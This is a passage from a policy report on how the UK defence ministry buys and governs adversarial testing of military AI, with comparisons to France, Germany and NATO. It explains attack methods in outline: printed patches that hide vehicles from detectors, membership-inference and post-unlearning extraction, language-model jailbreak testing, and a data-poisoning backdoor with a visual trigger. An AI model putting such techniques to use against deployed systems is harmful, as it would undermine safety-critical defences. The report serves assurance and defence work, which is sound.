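The study also counts the MOD's Responsible AI Senior Officers as an example of in-house assurance. These officers don't test systems, so defence has less in-house capacity than the example implies. The MOD already uses most of these arrangements at once. It has Dstl scientists, hires Advai and runs the Arena. But it has no rule for who does which part of a test, which the mixed arrangement would supply.

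### Working through the mixed model

One government interviewee described it as an ambition. Government sets the criteria and thresholds, outside providers test to them, and government validates the result.

For the drone's vehicle detector, the MOD might require that a printed roof panel, up to one metre square, hide no more than 10% of the vehicles the detector would otherwise find. It would also have to specify the attack budget, such as full access to the model and ten working days.

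A firm then runs the trial, and its best panel hides 28 of 400 vehicles, or 7%, so the detector passes. To check this, Dstl tries the same panel on 100 fresh vehicles and accepts the detector if the panel hides ten or fewer. If the true rate is 7%, Dstl has about a 9% chance of rejecting a detector that meets the standard. If the true rate is 15%, it has about a 10% chance of accepting one that does not meet it. Using 400 vehicles would cut both risks to about 1% or less, but Dstl would then be repeating the whole trial.

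That check would catch careless counting, a biased choice of vehicles or a dishonest report, but it would not reveal that the firm had overlooked a better panel. If a different pattern hides half the vehicles, both teams can measure 7% correctly and the detector will still fail in the field. So the validators need to design their own attacks, preferably before they see the firm's, which takes the same skills the MOD was already short of.

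The study is also vague about who tests and who validates. In one passage, "contractors and other external providers" test to the government's standard, but in another, industry "builds and assures", which would allow a supplier to test its own product. Both versions also let the government use an outside firm for validation. Under the loosest reading, the MOD would choose a number and contract out everything else. The model protects the MOD only if the supplier, the tester and the validator are separate and at least some of the validators are MOD staff.

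### Buying assurance without losing the ability to judge it

CSIS argues that the MOD's own testers may not keep up as the department buys more AI. It proposes a separate route for hiring accredited testers, called "assurance-as-a-service", which would also cover monitoring after deployment. The Defence Commercial Function, which oversees the department's buying, would create the route, and DAIC would specify the work and act as the technical buyer. The tester would not rely on the AI supplier for its fee.

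The objection to outside testing is that people learn to judge tests by doing them. Someone who has spent two weeks attacking a detector knows which attacks nearly worked, which ones there wasn't time to try and how much the result owes to luck. Little of this gets into the final report. If firms do all the attacking, the MOD will eventually have nobody who can tell a thorough test from a superficial one, and the firms will in effect set their own standard. Karner and colleagues list the loss of in-house skills as a drawback of outside testing but don't estimate how serious it would be.

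CSIS proposes that every procurement officer learn the basics of AI and that those managing riskier purchases study it in depth. They would earn certificates and take regular refresher courses. The MOD's AI skills framework, which covers five types of worker, would add a sixth for people who buy AI. Experts from industry and universities could join the MOD for fixed terms or serve as reservists. Some of this has begun. Commercial X, the MOD's team for buying new technology faster, took its first recruits for specialist training in March 2025 and has written a course with DAIC on buying AI.

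The need is real, since the parliamentary Defence Committee found in 2025 that AI expertise had little influence on decisions about what to buy. But these courses would mostly teach officials to be better buyers. Officials might learn to ask for the attack budget and the raw counts, which would be a big improvement, but still not notice that a tester had started every search from the same unpromising point. Secondees might notice, but the ministry would lose that skill when they left.

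The AI Security Institute has shown that government can hire specialists in attacking AI. It pays up to £145,000 a year, excluding its senior leaders, and some staff turned down much higher pay at AI companies. Twenty people at that top rate would cost the MOD £2.9 million a year in salaries, less than 1% of the average annual value of QinetiQ's extension. A team that size could repeat a sample of firms' tests, write secret attacks for the Arena and work alongside contractors on the most dangerous systems, but it couldn't test everything the forces buy.

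CSIS's route would be a good way to buy extra capacity if such a team were in place. Without one, DAIC would be a weak technical buyer. It has already contracted out much of its expertise, with Deloitte advising it on assurance and Advai helping it evaluate models, so it could have to rely on one contractor to judge another's work.

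## Who controls the testing firms and their work

A contractor that DAIC relies on to judge military AI may be sold, and the new owner may want its staff for other work. A country has a sovereign capability when it can do something without depending on another state's permission or a foreign firm's decisions. For AI testing, this depends on who owns the testing firm, where its people and data are, what rights the contract gives the MOD, and whether another tester could take over. A firm may be strong on one of these points and weak on another. For example, a British-owned company might refuse to hand over its attack code, while a foreign-owned one might do all its work in Britain and hand over everything.

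### Firms that change hands

On 6 January 2026 Accenture, a consultancy incorporated in Ireland and listed in New York, announced a deal to buy the British AI company Faculty. It completed the purchase in March. Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) describes Faculty as a startup that had worked closely with the government. Faculty's clients included the MOD, the NHS and OpenAI, and its website carried a testimonial about its red teaming from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Stack (2026). eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* reports that Faculty also worked with AI developers and the AI Security Institute on safety assessments of general-purpose models.

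The MOD has no public contract with Faculty for testing AI, so it did not lose a known tester when the firm was sold. The sale did leave one fewer independent British company with experience of attacking advanced models. Faculty's testers now work for Accenture, which took $1.1 billion of orders for advanced AI in a single quarter. Before hiring them, the MOD would have to check whether Accenture had built or installed any part of the system under test. This possible conflict of interest would be just as serious if a British defence contractor had bought Faculty.

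Faculty was already likely to be sold, because it was in the portfolio of a private-equity fund run by Apax, and such funds buy companies to sell them later. With the sale, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, took a wider job as Accenture's chief technology officer. A testing firm consists mostly of its people, so a buyer can change what the firm can do by giving a few of them other work.

In September 2025, foreign companies agreed to buy two other European firms that sold tools for attacking language models as well as protecting them. The US company F5 agreed to buy Dublin-based CalypsoAI, and the Israeli company Check Point agreed to buy Zurich-based Lakera.

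Mindgard has stayed independent, but its money and customers increasingly come from elsewhere. In August 2026 it raised $30 million (£22.2 million) from a group led by the US venture-capital firm Album VC. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* lists five other investors, from Europe and the US, and describes Mindgard as based in London and Boston. The university does not say how much each investor owns. It says Mindgard's customers are in fields such as finance, pharmaceuticals, gaming and healthcare, and does not mention any armed force.

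Mindgard raised about 29 times the £760,566 that public registers clearly show the MOD and its agencies spending on attacks against AI, so it will naturally build what banks and software firms want. Even if British investors owned every share, the MOD would have little influence over the company without becoming a much bigger customer.

### A red team that the MOD said it could not replace

In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) announced in *RT3-25* (2026) that it intended to give Accenture a £117,239 contract without competition. Accenture's team would carry out a "full spectrum" simulated attack on one system, report on it and help to address the weaknesses. The notice describes a cyber exercise, in which testers play hackers, and does not mention AI, but it is still a useful public example of the terms on which the MOD hires a private red team.

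Most of the terms concern people and data. Accenture had to use staff based in the UK and keep all MOD data in the country. Technical staff needed SC clearance, which the government requires for regular access to secret material, and the team had to be able to work at MOD sites. The published requirements contain nothing about who owns the supplier, and Accenture qualified through its UK subsidiary.

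Such terms make it harder for a foreign parent to see British data. They can't stop the parent from closing the team, raising its prices or moving the testers to more profitable work.

The MOD gave a technical reason for not holding a competition. It wrote that a different supplier's services would be incompatible with "existing REDSHOE activity" and would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties". It did not explain what REDSHOE is. If its account is accurate, this is vendor lock-in, where a buyer cannot change supplier without disproportionate cost or delay. The job was due to last less than seven weeks.

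A less worrying explanation is that keeping the same team may simply have been the easiest choice. Accenture had apparently won earlier work of the same kind in a competition, since the MOD described the new contract as further services following one. The MOD was also short of time. It published the notice on 9 February, planned to sign as early as 12 February and needed the work finished by 31 March, the end of the financial year. Procurement law allows direct awards only on certain grounds, so officials have to describe their reasons in those terms.

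An AI project could become locked in to one testing firm in a similar way. Suppose a firm tests a vehicle detector every six months and keeps its attack code. If a new firm finds that its own patches hide 30% of vehicles where the old firm's hid 15%, the MOD can't tell whether the detector got worse or the new testers are better. If the MOD had the old firm's code, it could rerun that attack to check. It could also give every third or fourth test to a second firm, which would cost more but would mean another firm already knew the system.

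### Whether the government can stop a sale

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives the government its main power over ownership. A buyer must notify the government before taking control of a company that does certain sensitive work in 17 sectors, including AI, defence and critical supplies to government. The duty normally begins when a buyer's stake passes 25%. The Act sets no minimum turnover, so the duty can apply to a testing firm with ten staff, and a deal completed without the required approval is void, according to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*.

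The government rarely blocks a deal. In the year to March 2026 it received 1,324 notifications and called in 54 deals for a detailed review, according to the law firm BCLP's *UK Investment Screening* (2026). It issued nine final orders, which are legally binding, and only one stopped a deal. Norman (2026) reported in *Government intervenes on foreign takeover bids for UK defence* that the government had called in 24 bids from foreign buyers, but calling in a bid only starts the detailed review.

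American buyers seldom meet resistance. *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that investors from allied countries get no fast track and that US buyers were subject to two of the nine orders. According to BCLP, 28% of accepted notifications involved US investors. That would be more than 300 deals, of which well under 1% ended in an order. Few of those deals can have involved companies that test military AI, but a US purchase of such a company would probably be approved, perhaps with conditions.

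It isn't publicly known whether the government reviewed the sale of Faculty to Accenture. The government has to publish final orders, which can block a sale or attach conditions to it, but not notifications or clearances. As of 22 April 2026, after the sale had closed, the UK government's running list, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), had no entry for it.

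Accenture probably did notify the government, because Faculty's work with AI and defence falls close to several of the 17 sectors and the penalty for a mistake is severe. The dates fit an ordinary clearance. Officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a filing and 29 more to clear it, so a filing made on the day of the announcement would have been cleared in early March. This is weak evidence, because sales can also take two months for other reasons.

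A member of the House of Lords asked ministers what the sale of Faculty meant for keeping fast-growing AI companies in Britain (Parallel Parliament, *Accenture*, 2026). Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that Faculty was an "excellent example" of a British startup succeeding globally. She also described up to £100 million of support for companies that make AI hardware, but did not mention national security or testing.

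### What screening would do for a testing firm

If the government did intervene, it would most likely allow the sale with conditions. According to Paul, Weiss, most of its orders so far have required changes to how a British business is run, to protect sensitive assets, data and contracts. For a testing firm, the government might require the buyer to keep MOD data away from the parent company, continue existing contracts and maintain a security-cleared team in Britain, but no order could make the specialists stay.

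Undoing a sale later would be even less useful. A company with Chinese state-linked backers bought most of FTDI, a British chip business, in December 2021. The government called in the deal in November 2023 and ordered a sale a year later. After a failed court challenge, officials approved a new buyer in July 2026, four and a half years after the purchase. A chip business may keep its designs and products for that long, but most of a testing firm's specialists might have left by then, and its attack methods would be out of date.

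The AI definition in the current rules covers companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking things, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. A firm that attacks object detectors probably falls within it, though a firm that only breaks other companies' models might argue that it develops no AI. In July 2025 the UK government proposed to remove that definition and explicitly cover the testing and evaluation of AI safety or security (*National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, 2025).

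Businesses objected that the draft would cover routine checks. Some suggested limiting it to sensitive activities, such as testing the most advanced models or selling technical testing as a service. In March 2026 the government agreed to exclude testing that companies do as part of ordinary deployment, and said it would reconsider which other kinds matter to national security (UK government, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, 2026). The new rules had not reached Parliament by September. The old rules apply until the new ones take effect (UK government, *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*).

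If the AI definition covered only tests of the most advanced models, it could exclude a company that tests drone cameras by attacking them. Many such companies would still need approval for a sale, because the 2025 draft also covers government suppliers whose contracts require SC-cleared staff. A young firm with good methods but no defence contract yet could fall outside both rules, and a foreign buyer could acquire it cheaply.

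Venture funding is harder to screen than a takeover. Six investors could together own most of a company without anyone having to notify the government, if each held less than 25%. Officials can still act on small stakes if they learn of them. One published order concerns the purchase of 12.93% of Paragraf, a British electronics company, by an investor from the United Arab Emirates.

All this depends on whether the government regards AI testing as something Britain must control. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved the investment screening unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department. The law firm BCLP sees no sign that the unit will intervene less. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, finds it uncertain which capabilities the government will decide to keep under British control.

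### The state as shareholder and customer

The government can also buy shares. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies. In November 2026 the unit's fund and NSSIF, a government fund and partner in the AI Model Arena, invested in Agon, a British company that makes autonomous defence systems. A public stake can give the state early warning of a sale and perhaps a vote on it. It can also create a conflict of interest. If Agon submitted a model to the Arena, one of the platform's partners would profit from a good score.

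Government spending is another way to keep British firms independent. On 26 March 2026 ministers named AI as one of four critical security sectors and told departments to prioritise British business "where necessary" to protect national security, according to the UK government's *British shipbuilding, steel, AI and energy infrastructure to be prioritised*. Departments must use British steel or justify buying foreign steel, but the announcement contains no such rule for AI, so the MOD can still choose a foreign tester if it sees no threat to national security.

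The UK government published further guidance in June. According to *Government procurement to prioritise national security*, the guidance sets out how departments can use the national security exemption in the Procurement Act 2023, and officials in key departments will oversee its use. A project team could probably use the exemption to reserve a sensitive adversarial test for British firms. Neither announcement defines a British firm. In June the government counted £5 billion of new contracts for "British founded-firms", a description that would still fit Faculty after its sale.

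Ministers also told departments in March to consider whether work under service contracts worth more than £1 million would be better done in-house. The instruction might have helped Dstl build up its own team of attackers, but most of this work falls below the threshold. The three confirmed contracts for attacking AI were each worth less than £320,000.

The largest new source of money is the Sovereign AI research and development procurement scheme. Its budget was up to £100 million when it opened in August 2026, and £180 million by December. It is separate from the framework for military decision tools, which is also worth £180 million. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) says that contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million and that applicants need no minimum turnover or cash reserves. Winners may get some money upfront, and they keep the intellectual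 property. These terms would remove several obstacles that keep small testing firms out of defence.

The first two contracts went to Arondite and Doubleword, neither of which is a testing firm. The Cabinet Office announced on 2 December that Arondite's £3.1 million contract will let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword won £2 million to make AI cheaper to run on British computers. Arondite's work could greatly increase the demand for testing, because a planning system that was safe with one model may be easy to fool with the next. If units can change models in an afternoon, testers will need to have attacked each model beforehand.

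In one of the scheme's four themes, companies will work with the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to assess and reduce the risks of AI agents, which is close to adversarial testing. The scheme pays for research before a product is ready for sale, so a firm could use it to build a testing tool but would need other contracts to keep testing. The published terms do not mention any limit on selling the company afterwards. The state could pay for an attack tool and let the firm keep it, and a foreign buyer could then acquire both.

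### What the contract can secure

A contract can protect the MOD's access to tests even when the MOD has no control over the firm's shares. Under the MOD's standard conditions, a supplier must report a change of control, and the MOD may then end the contract. Ending it would protect sensitive data from an unwelcome owner but leave the project without a tester.

Other rights are less settled. In JSP 936 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) says that contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models, and should make clear who owns them and the tests. This is a recommendation, so a team can comply with the directive even if its contract lacks these rights. The think tank CSIS overstates the directive when it describes it as giving the MOD a right of access to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and evaluation code. CSIS has better support for saying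 that the MOD's standard intellectual property clauses were written for patents, designs and technical documents and do not cover model weights or training data.

CSIS proposes standard clauses for larger AI contracts. It wrote them for companies that supply AI, but most would also suit companies that test it, as the right-hand column shows.

| Term | Status in December 2026 | What it could do in a testing contract |
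|---|---|---|
| End the contract if the supplier changes hands | Exists in standard MOD conditions | Keep new data from an unwelcome owner |
| Access to data, algorithms and models | JSP 936: "should consider" | Let an outside firm attack the real model |
| Clear ownership of tests | JSP 936: "should" | Settle whether the MOD can reuse an attack |
| Escrow, with a neutral third party holding key material | Proposed by CSIS | Release the attack code if the firm fails or refuses access |
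| Step-in rights | Proposed by CSIS | Let the MOD take over an unfinished test |
| Named successor | Proposed by CSIS | Have a second firm ready to start |
| Minimum notice of withdrawal or major change | Proposed by CSIS | Stop a new owner from pulling out overnight |
| Exit and portability terms | Proposed by CSIS | Make the firm hand over its tools in a usable form |
| Disclosure of the supply chain | Proposed by CSIS | Reveal which foreign models and computers the tester relies on |

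The MOD publishes few of its contracts in full, so some may already contain terms that the table lists as proposed. CSIS wants standard wording that officials can reuse, so that each project team does not have to negotiate it alone.

The clauses work best together. Suppose a new foreign owner decides to end a testing firm's defence work. With three months' notice, code in escrow and a named successor, the successor can rerun the firm's last test on the same model. If it gets the same result, it can take over with some confidence. Step-in rights alone would achieve much less, because the MOD has few people who could take over the testing. Code in escrow also becomes outdated as software libraries change and the firm improves its attacks, so the MOD should require regular deposits and have somebody outside the firm run the code once a year.

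Small firms may resist these clauses because an investor will pay less for a company if a customer can take over its work or obtain its main product. The clauses will be easier to accept if escrow opens only in defined circumstances.

Foreign export controls can limit all of these rights, for both the testing tools and the AI. If a tool was built partly abroad, the MOD might own a copy and still need another government's permission to pass it to a new contractor.

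### Whether sovereignty means being able to test

*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a techUK guest article, argues that British ministers and companies concentrate on the wrong things when they debate where data sits, who owns the computers and where models run. It argues that a country can control all of these and still not know how a system will behave in real conditions. If the country cannot find the failures itself, it has to believe the vendor, and its sovereignty is only an appearance. The article concludes that the government should fund assurance as critical national infrastructure and build it into procurement. It adds that the MOD has more than 400 AI initiatives under way, while the organisations able to test them are scattered and short of resources.

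The article's main example is the dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. In its account, the US military faced losing an AI system embedded across its operations, and had no adequate substitute and no independent way to evaluate the system. Anthropic said that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the US government disagreed. The article calls this an "assurance failure" because the two sides had no shared basis for settling the question.

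The example supports only part of the argument. Independent tests could have narrowed the disagreement by showing how often the model made mistakes in a given task, but someone would still have had to decide how many mistakes are acceptable in a weapon. Test results also would not have given the military a replacement if it lost the model. That problem came from the contract terms and the difficulty of replacing the model, and a country with excellent testers could face it too. The article also offers no evidence that the US military was unable to evaluate the model.

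Despite these objections, the article is right that a buyer who can't test a system has no sound basis for deciding whether to keep, repair or replace it. But it counts "specialist AI assurance companies" among Britain's strengths, and companies can be sold. If the MOD relies on such firms to verify AI, its ability to do so is only as secure as its access to their people and methods.

Building up one national champion and protecting it from foreign buyers would leave the MOD with a single point of failure. If the champion overlooked a type of attack, every system it had passed might share the weakness, and if it failed as a business, all the testing would stop. Two competing firms offer more protection as long as they work differently. If each finds 60% of a model's weaknesses and their methods are unrelated, together they will find 84%, but a second firm that uses the same methods as the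 first adds almost nothing.

Allied firms may also be better at some tests. A US company that attacks new language models every week could find faults that a small British firm would miss. The UK government says that close allies will often have suppliers well placed to meet British security needs. The MOD could let an allied firm attack the commercial model behind a planning tool, then use cleared staff in Britain to test the finished tool with classified data. The MOD would lose some skill in the second stage, but it would not have to show the firm its plans.

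Even a wholly British tester depends on the developer when the model is foreign. If the developer allows access only through an online service, testers are limited to black-box attacks. The developer can also change the model after the test or cut off the tester's account. The AI Security Institute has no legal power to prevent this, and a private firm has even less leverage. Under its new contract, Doubleword will give the government access, on computers in Britain, to leading open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Testers can study such a model from the inside, and the developer can't take back a copy they already have. For closed models, the MOD needs the developer to agree to the same kind of access, and it will have the most leverage before it signs a contract with that developer.

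## France, Germany and other European allies, and testing through NATO and the EU

France and Germany also depend on outside developers, and both governments want to be able to examine the AI they buy. France has a state agency for military AI and looks for new security tools through competitions. Germany has written firmer rules than the UK on who should check a model, and it funds long-term research into robust AI. The main official documents in both countries don't name a company like Advai, a small specialist with contracts to attack military models, although either ministry could have such a contract without publicising it. NATO and the EU set standards and fund research but leave most testing to their members.

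### France's AI agency

In March 2025 AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, opened a research centre on the campus of the École polytechnique, near Paris, where the minister announced €15 million of investment, according to the ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025). AMIAD's *Expert sécurité de l'IA*, a job notice for a post starting in July 2025, asked for an AI security specialist with five to ten years' experience and ruled out remote work. The notice shows that the agency wanted this skill on its own staff, though not how many such specialists it employs. Because AMIAD also develops AI for the armed forces, somebody else should test its systems by attacking them, as with Dstl and its ANVIL vision system.

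LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, is the obvious candidate for a neutral state tester. It is roughly the counterpart of the UK's National Physical Laboratory. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), lists LNE and AMIAD among the experts who helped it write an analysis of the cyber risks to AI, which 19 countries signed. ANSSI then used the analysis in an exercise on how organisations should respond to an attack on an AI system. This is good evidence that LNE advises the government on AI security, but it doesn't show that LNE tests military models by attacking them.

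### Stealing secrets from a model

The DGA, which buys equipment for the French forces, invited outsiders to attack AI in a public challenge for its November 2023 conference on defence AI in Rennes. Héliou, Thouvenot and colleagues (2024), who work for the winner, the defence company Thales, describe the challenge in *AI Friendly Hacker*. Both tasks involved getting information out of a model, not hiding a vehicle from a detector.

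In the first task, contestants received a set of images and had to identify which the developers had used for training. This is possible because a model usually makes smaller errors on images it was trained on. For example, an attacker with 100 training images and 100 others might label every image with an error below some threshold as a training image. If 80 of the training images and 30 of the others fall below the threshold, the attacker correctly labels 80 training images and 70 others, or 75% of the 200, compared with 50% for guessing.

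An enemy who captured a drone could use the same method to find out whether its developers had photographs of a particular secret aircraft, and so whether somebody had been close enough to take them. The enemy would need candidate photographs to test, but they would have plenty of pictures of their own aircraft.

The second task concerned "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove the influence of certain training data from a finished model. *AI Friendly Hackers*, a set of slides from the Thales team, describes the attack as recovering sensitive information from a model after unlearning. If an ally withdrew permission to use images it had shared, a defence ministry might use unlearning and assume that the model retained no trace of them. The Thales result suggests that the ministry should test this before giving the model to anyone else.

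A detector that resists every printed adversarial patch can still leak its training data, so a buyer who wants protection against both has to order a test for each. JSP 936 and most British contracts for adversarial testing of AI concentrate on wrong outputs.

Thales says in *French MoD challenge* that its team also presented ways to defend military and civil AI. Thales also says the team has since built BattleBox, a toolbox for assessing how well AI systems withstand attacks, including attempts to extract sensitive information. Thales is describing its own products, but the DGA's prize gives its claims some independent support.

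The French state owns about a quarter of Thales, so the government would have a say in any attempt to buy the company. That makes the attack team more secure against foreign takeover than most small testing firms. However, the team is less independent, because Thales sells sensors, command systems and AI to the armed forces and could have to test a rival's product or its own. The team could safely search for faults in Thales products before delivery, but the DGA would need a different tester when deciding whether to accept them.

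### A prize for attacking, and one for proving

The ministry ran a second competition with its innovation agency and its cyber command. More than ten companies and laboratories entered, and experts from AMIAD and the DGA sat on the jury. The ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) names two winners with very different approaches.

PRISM Eval, a small company, won with a tool that tests language models. The tool combines basic attack behaviours into many attacks, then checks whether the model produces dangerous content, gives away sensitive information or ignores its safeguards. The ministry mentions its internal chatbot, GenIAlly, as an example of the type of model the tool is meant for, but doesn't say that PRISM Eval has tested it.

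The other winner was CEA-List, a laboratory of France's public research body for atomic and alternative energy. One of its two tools, PyRAT, tries to prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. Unlike an adversarial test, a proof covers every change in the permitted set, including those nobody thought to try.

A very small model shows how this works. Suppose it looks at two features of an image, *a* and *b*, and calls the object a lorry whenever this margin is above zero:

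margin = 3a − 2b + 0.5

For one image, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, so the margin is 1.5. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 can reduce the margin most by lowering *a* and raising *b*, which reduces it by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The margin stays at 1.0 or more, so no change of that size can make the model miss the lorry. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.4, the margin can fall to −0.5, and the attack succeeds.

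A real network has millions of such steps, with bends in between, and usually nobody can calculate its exact worst case. A verification tool instead calculates a range that is certain to include every possible result. If the whole range is above zero, the model is safe against those changes. If part of the range is below zero, there may be a successful attack, or the tool may have calculated too wide a range. The buyer cannot tell which and still needs somebody to search for an attack.

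The other difficulty is defining which image changes the proof must cover. A rule that every pixel may change by 1% is easy to express mathematically, and the ministry describes PyRAT as protection against changes too small to notice. It is much harder to define how a printed panel on a muddy lorry might look from any angle and in any light. A supplier could therefore have a valid proof that its detector is robust to small pixel changes, even if a patch on a vehicle's roof defeats it.

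CEA-List offers PARTICUL for visible patches. It learns which parts recur across a set of images, such as the wheels and windows of vehicles, and uses them to calculate a confidence score for each new image. An image with a patch over the expected parts should get a low score, which warns the user not to rely on the answer. But an attacker who knows about PARTICUL can design a patch that fools the detector and keeps the score high. The ministry's announcement includes no test results, so it doesn't show how well the tool would cope with such an attack.

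The announcement also doesn't mention a contract or any right for the ministry to use the winning tools. France will probably keep access to CEA-List's tools, because the state funds the laboratory. PRISM Eval is a private company and could be sold, as several European AI security firms have been.

The government may now find it easier to reserve work for French companies. At the opening of AMIAD's new building in Bruz, the defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest for France, according to AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle*. The wording resembles Article 346 of the EU's main treaty, which lets a member state set aside the normal rules on open competition to protect the "essential interests of its security". If the declaration is meant to invoke that article, the DGA could keep a French testing firm in business without inviting bids from the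 rest of Europe, though the declaration would not stop the firm's owners from selling it.

### Germany's rules on who may check a model

The German defence ministry (BMVg) brought a new AI policy into force on 9 April 2026. BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is the public version of a classified document. It covers the armed forces (the Bundeswehr) and the ministry's administration, and it is firmer than JSP 936 about who has to check a model.

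| Testing rule | UK (JSP 936) | Germany (2026 policy) |
|---|---|---|
| People outside the development team check the model | Appears only in a definition | Must |
| Keep data for the final check separate from training data | Must | Must |
| Check the model again after retraining | Must | Must |
| Look at behaviour when things go wrong | Must demonstrate safe behaviour outside the design domain | Must check behaviour in fault situations |
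| Consider how an enemy could interfere | Must analyse | Listed among the risks to manage |
| Commission a red team | Not named | Not named in the testing rules |

The German ministry requires validation by "qualified specialist staff" who were not directly involved in developing the system, which it calls the four-eyes principle. These staff could still work for the supplier, so the rule does not require third-party assurance. But it gives a project team a clear reason to reject a test report signed by the people who trained the model. A British team would struggle to find such a reason in JSP 936.

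German project teams must also test a system with representative data before it can be approved for use. For high-risk systems, the ministry requires at least a "zero-failure test", which presumably means a set of cases that the model must handle without a single mistake.

The strictness of such a test depends on its size. A model that fails once in every 1,000 cases has a 74% chance of passing a test of 300 cases without a failure, but only a 5% chance of passing one of 3,000. A project team that wants its system approved therefore has a reason to keep the test small, and the public version of the policy sets no minimum size. The public version also applies the requirement to AI that the Bundeswehr has developed or developed further. A finished product bought from a company might fall outside that wording, although the general duty to validate would still apply.

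Validation includes checking robustness to changed inputs, and the ministry lists hostile attacks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in a language model's input) as examples of risks. Like JSP 936, the policy implies adversarial testing but doesn't clearly require it, so a team could record hostile attacks in its risk file without testing for them. The ministry also tells people applying the policy to avoid significantly restricting or delaying the use of AI, which won't encourage teams to choose longer tests.

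Much of the system for managing risk does not exist yet. The ministry still has to write a separate regulation on it and develop the checklist it plans to use for regular audits.

### What German contracts should secure

The policy is more specific about dependence on suppliers. The ministry wants to avoid closed, proprietary software where possible, so that it can see how an algorithm works and keep control of its data. Such access would greatly help testers, because they could run white-box attacks.

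The ministry also warns of the risks of relying on a single provider and of losing control over data when it works with outside companies. It prefers AI developers certified by national bodies, the EU or NATO, but it sets no similar standard of skill for firms that test AI by attacking it.

In one passage, the ministry comes close to providing a contractual right to independent testing. It says that certain measures must form a binding minimum standard in specifications, contracts and acceptance procedures, and that they are subject to independent checks. The passage is in the section on reducing bias, so it probably covers only measures against bias. If the ministry meant it to cover all validation and testing, the procurement office, BAAINBw, would have a much stronger basis than its British counterpart for demanding evidence of robustness.

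A British testing firm might find some of the security rules difficult. The ministry warns that other countries' laws could force companies to hand over information, and it wants to control access by nationals of "third states". It doesn't say which countries it means, and elsewhere it names the UK as a partner whose forces must be able to work with Germany's. Still, a German official would find it easier to justify hiring a German firm to attack a classified model.

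### Who could do the testing in Germany

The ministry asked the Bundeswehr's two universities, in Hamburg and Munich, to study how far Germany controls its own military AI. Two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's large applied research organisation, helped. One specialises in image analysis and the other in communication and information processing, skills that a testing laboratory would need. The resulting study, *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), calls for standard test methods, a common framework for checking safety-critical models, and national standards for the skills of the people who examine and approve them. The military quality criteria for those tests are "still to be defined".

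These recommendations suggest that as of February 2026 Germany had no common military test for AI and too few qualified examiners. The study's definition of sovereignty also includes the ability to switch an AI system off when necessary. This is a useful addition to the British debate because testers may find a fault that nobody can repair quickly, and a force that can't manage without the system will be tempted to keep using it.

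The study shows that Fraunhofer advises the ministry on AI. Neither the study's recommendations nor the ministry's policy assigns a Fraunhofer institute to attack the Bundeswehr's models or mentions a startup contracted to do so.

### Five years of research on robust AI

Germany's largest confirmed spending in this field goes to research. The Cyberagentur, an agency for high-risk cybersecurity research, says the federal government owns it and the defence and interior ministries direct it jointly. In 2023 it announced a five-year, €25 million programme called Robust and Secure Machine Learning. The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which does comparable work, started with £8.2 million.

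The Cyberagentur runs the programme as a knockout competition. Eleven teams submitted short concepts, and a jury that included the armed forces and the federal cybersecurity office chose five (Cyberagentur, *Focus*). Three consortia remained for the third phase, which ran from December 2024 to November 2025. One developed a toolkit for measuring model reliability, another worked on AI agents that attack and defend a system in turn, and the third worked on a framework for checking a system against a detailed list of threats (Cyberagentur).

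All three have moved on to the fourth phase. Cyberagentur's *AI training under fire* says that they will now try to protect the training process, for instance against poisoned data. An enemy might slip a few hundred pictures into a training set, each showing a lorry with a small yellow triangle and labelled "tree". The finished detector may then find ordinary lorries as well as before but ignore any lorry with a yellow triangle. A normal accuracy test would miss this unless the test images happened to include the triangle. A firm that tests only finished models has to search for the trigger, so it helps if the developer can also show where the training data came from.

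The final phase, planned for around the end of 2027, will go to one team. This kind of competition keeps several methods in development while nobody knows which will work, and gives each team more time than Advai had under its one-year DASA contracts. But the losing teams may break up, which could leave the state with one supplier.

The Cyberagentur is using pre-commercial procurement (Cyberagentur), in which a public buyer pays for research without promising to buy the product. Companies usually keep their intellectual property under such contracts, while the buyer gets the right to use the results. Similar terms would suit small British testing firms.

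The Bundeswehr can't rely on these results for its next purchase. The third phase concentrated on critical infrastructure, situation centres and the analysis of public information, so a tool built for those uses would need adapting before it could test a drone's camera. The Cyberagentur also accepts that the programme may not achieve its aims. That is a reasonable risk for research, but the Bundeswehr will need people to attack its current models in the meantime.

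### What NATO tests, and what it leaves to its members

NATO members agreed in 2021 on six principles for using AI in defence. One of them, reliability, requires members to test the safety, security and robustness of AI throughout its life, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures" (NATO). That wording lets each country decide how to test.

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board turns the principles into practical guidance. Each member country nominates one person to the board, which writes toolkits that national governments can choose to use. The leaders of NATO's own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles. NATO's description of the board mentions no laboratory and no power to inspect a member's systems. NATO also warns the board not to create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI.

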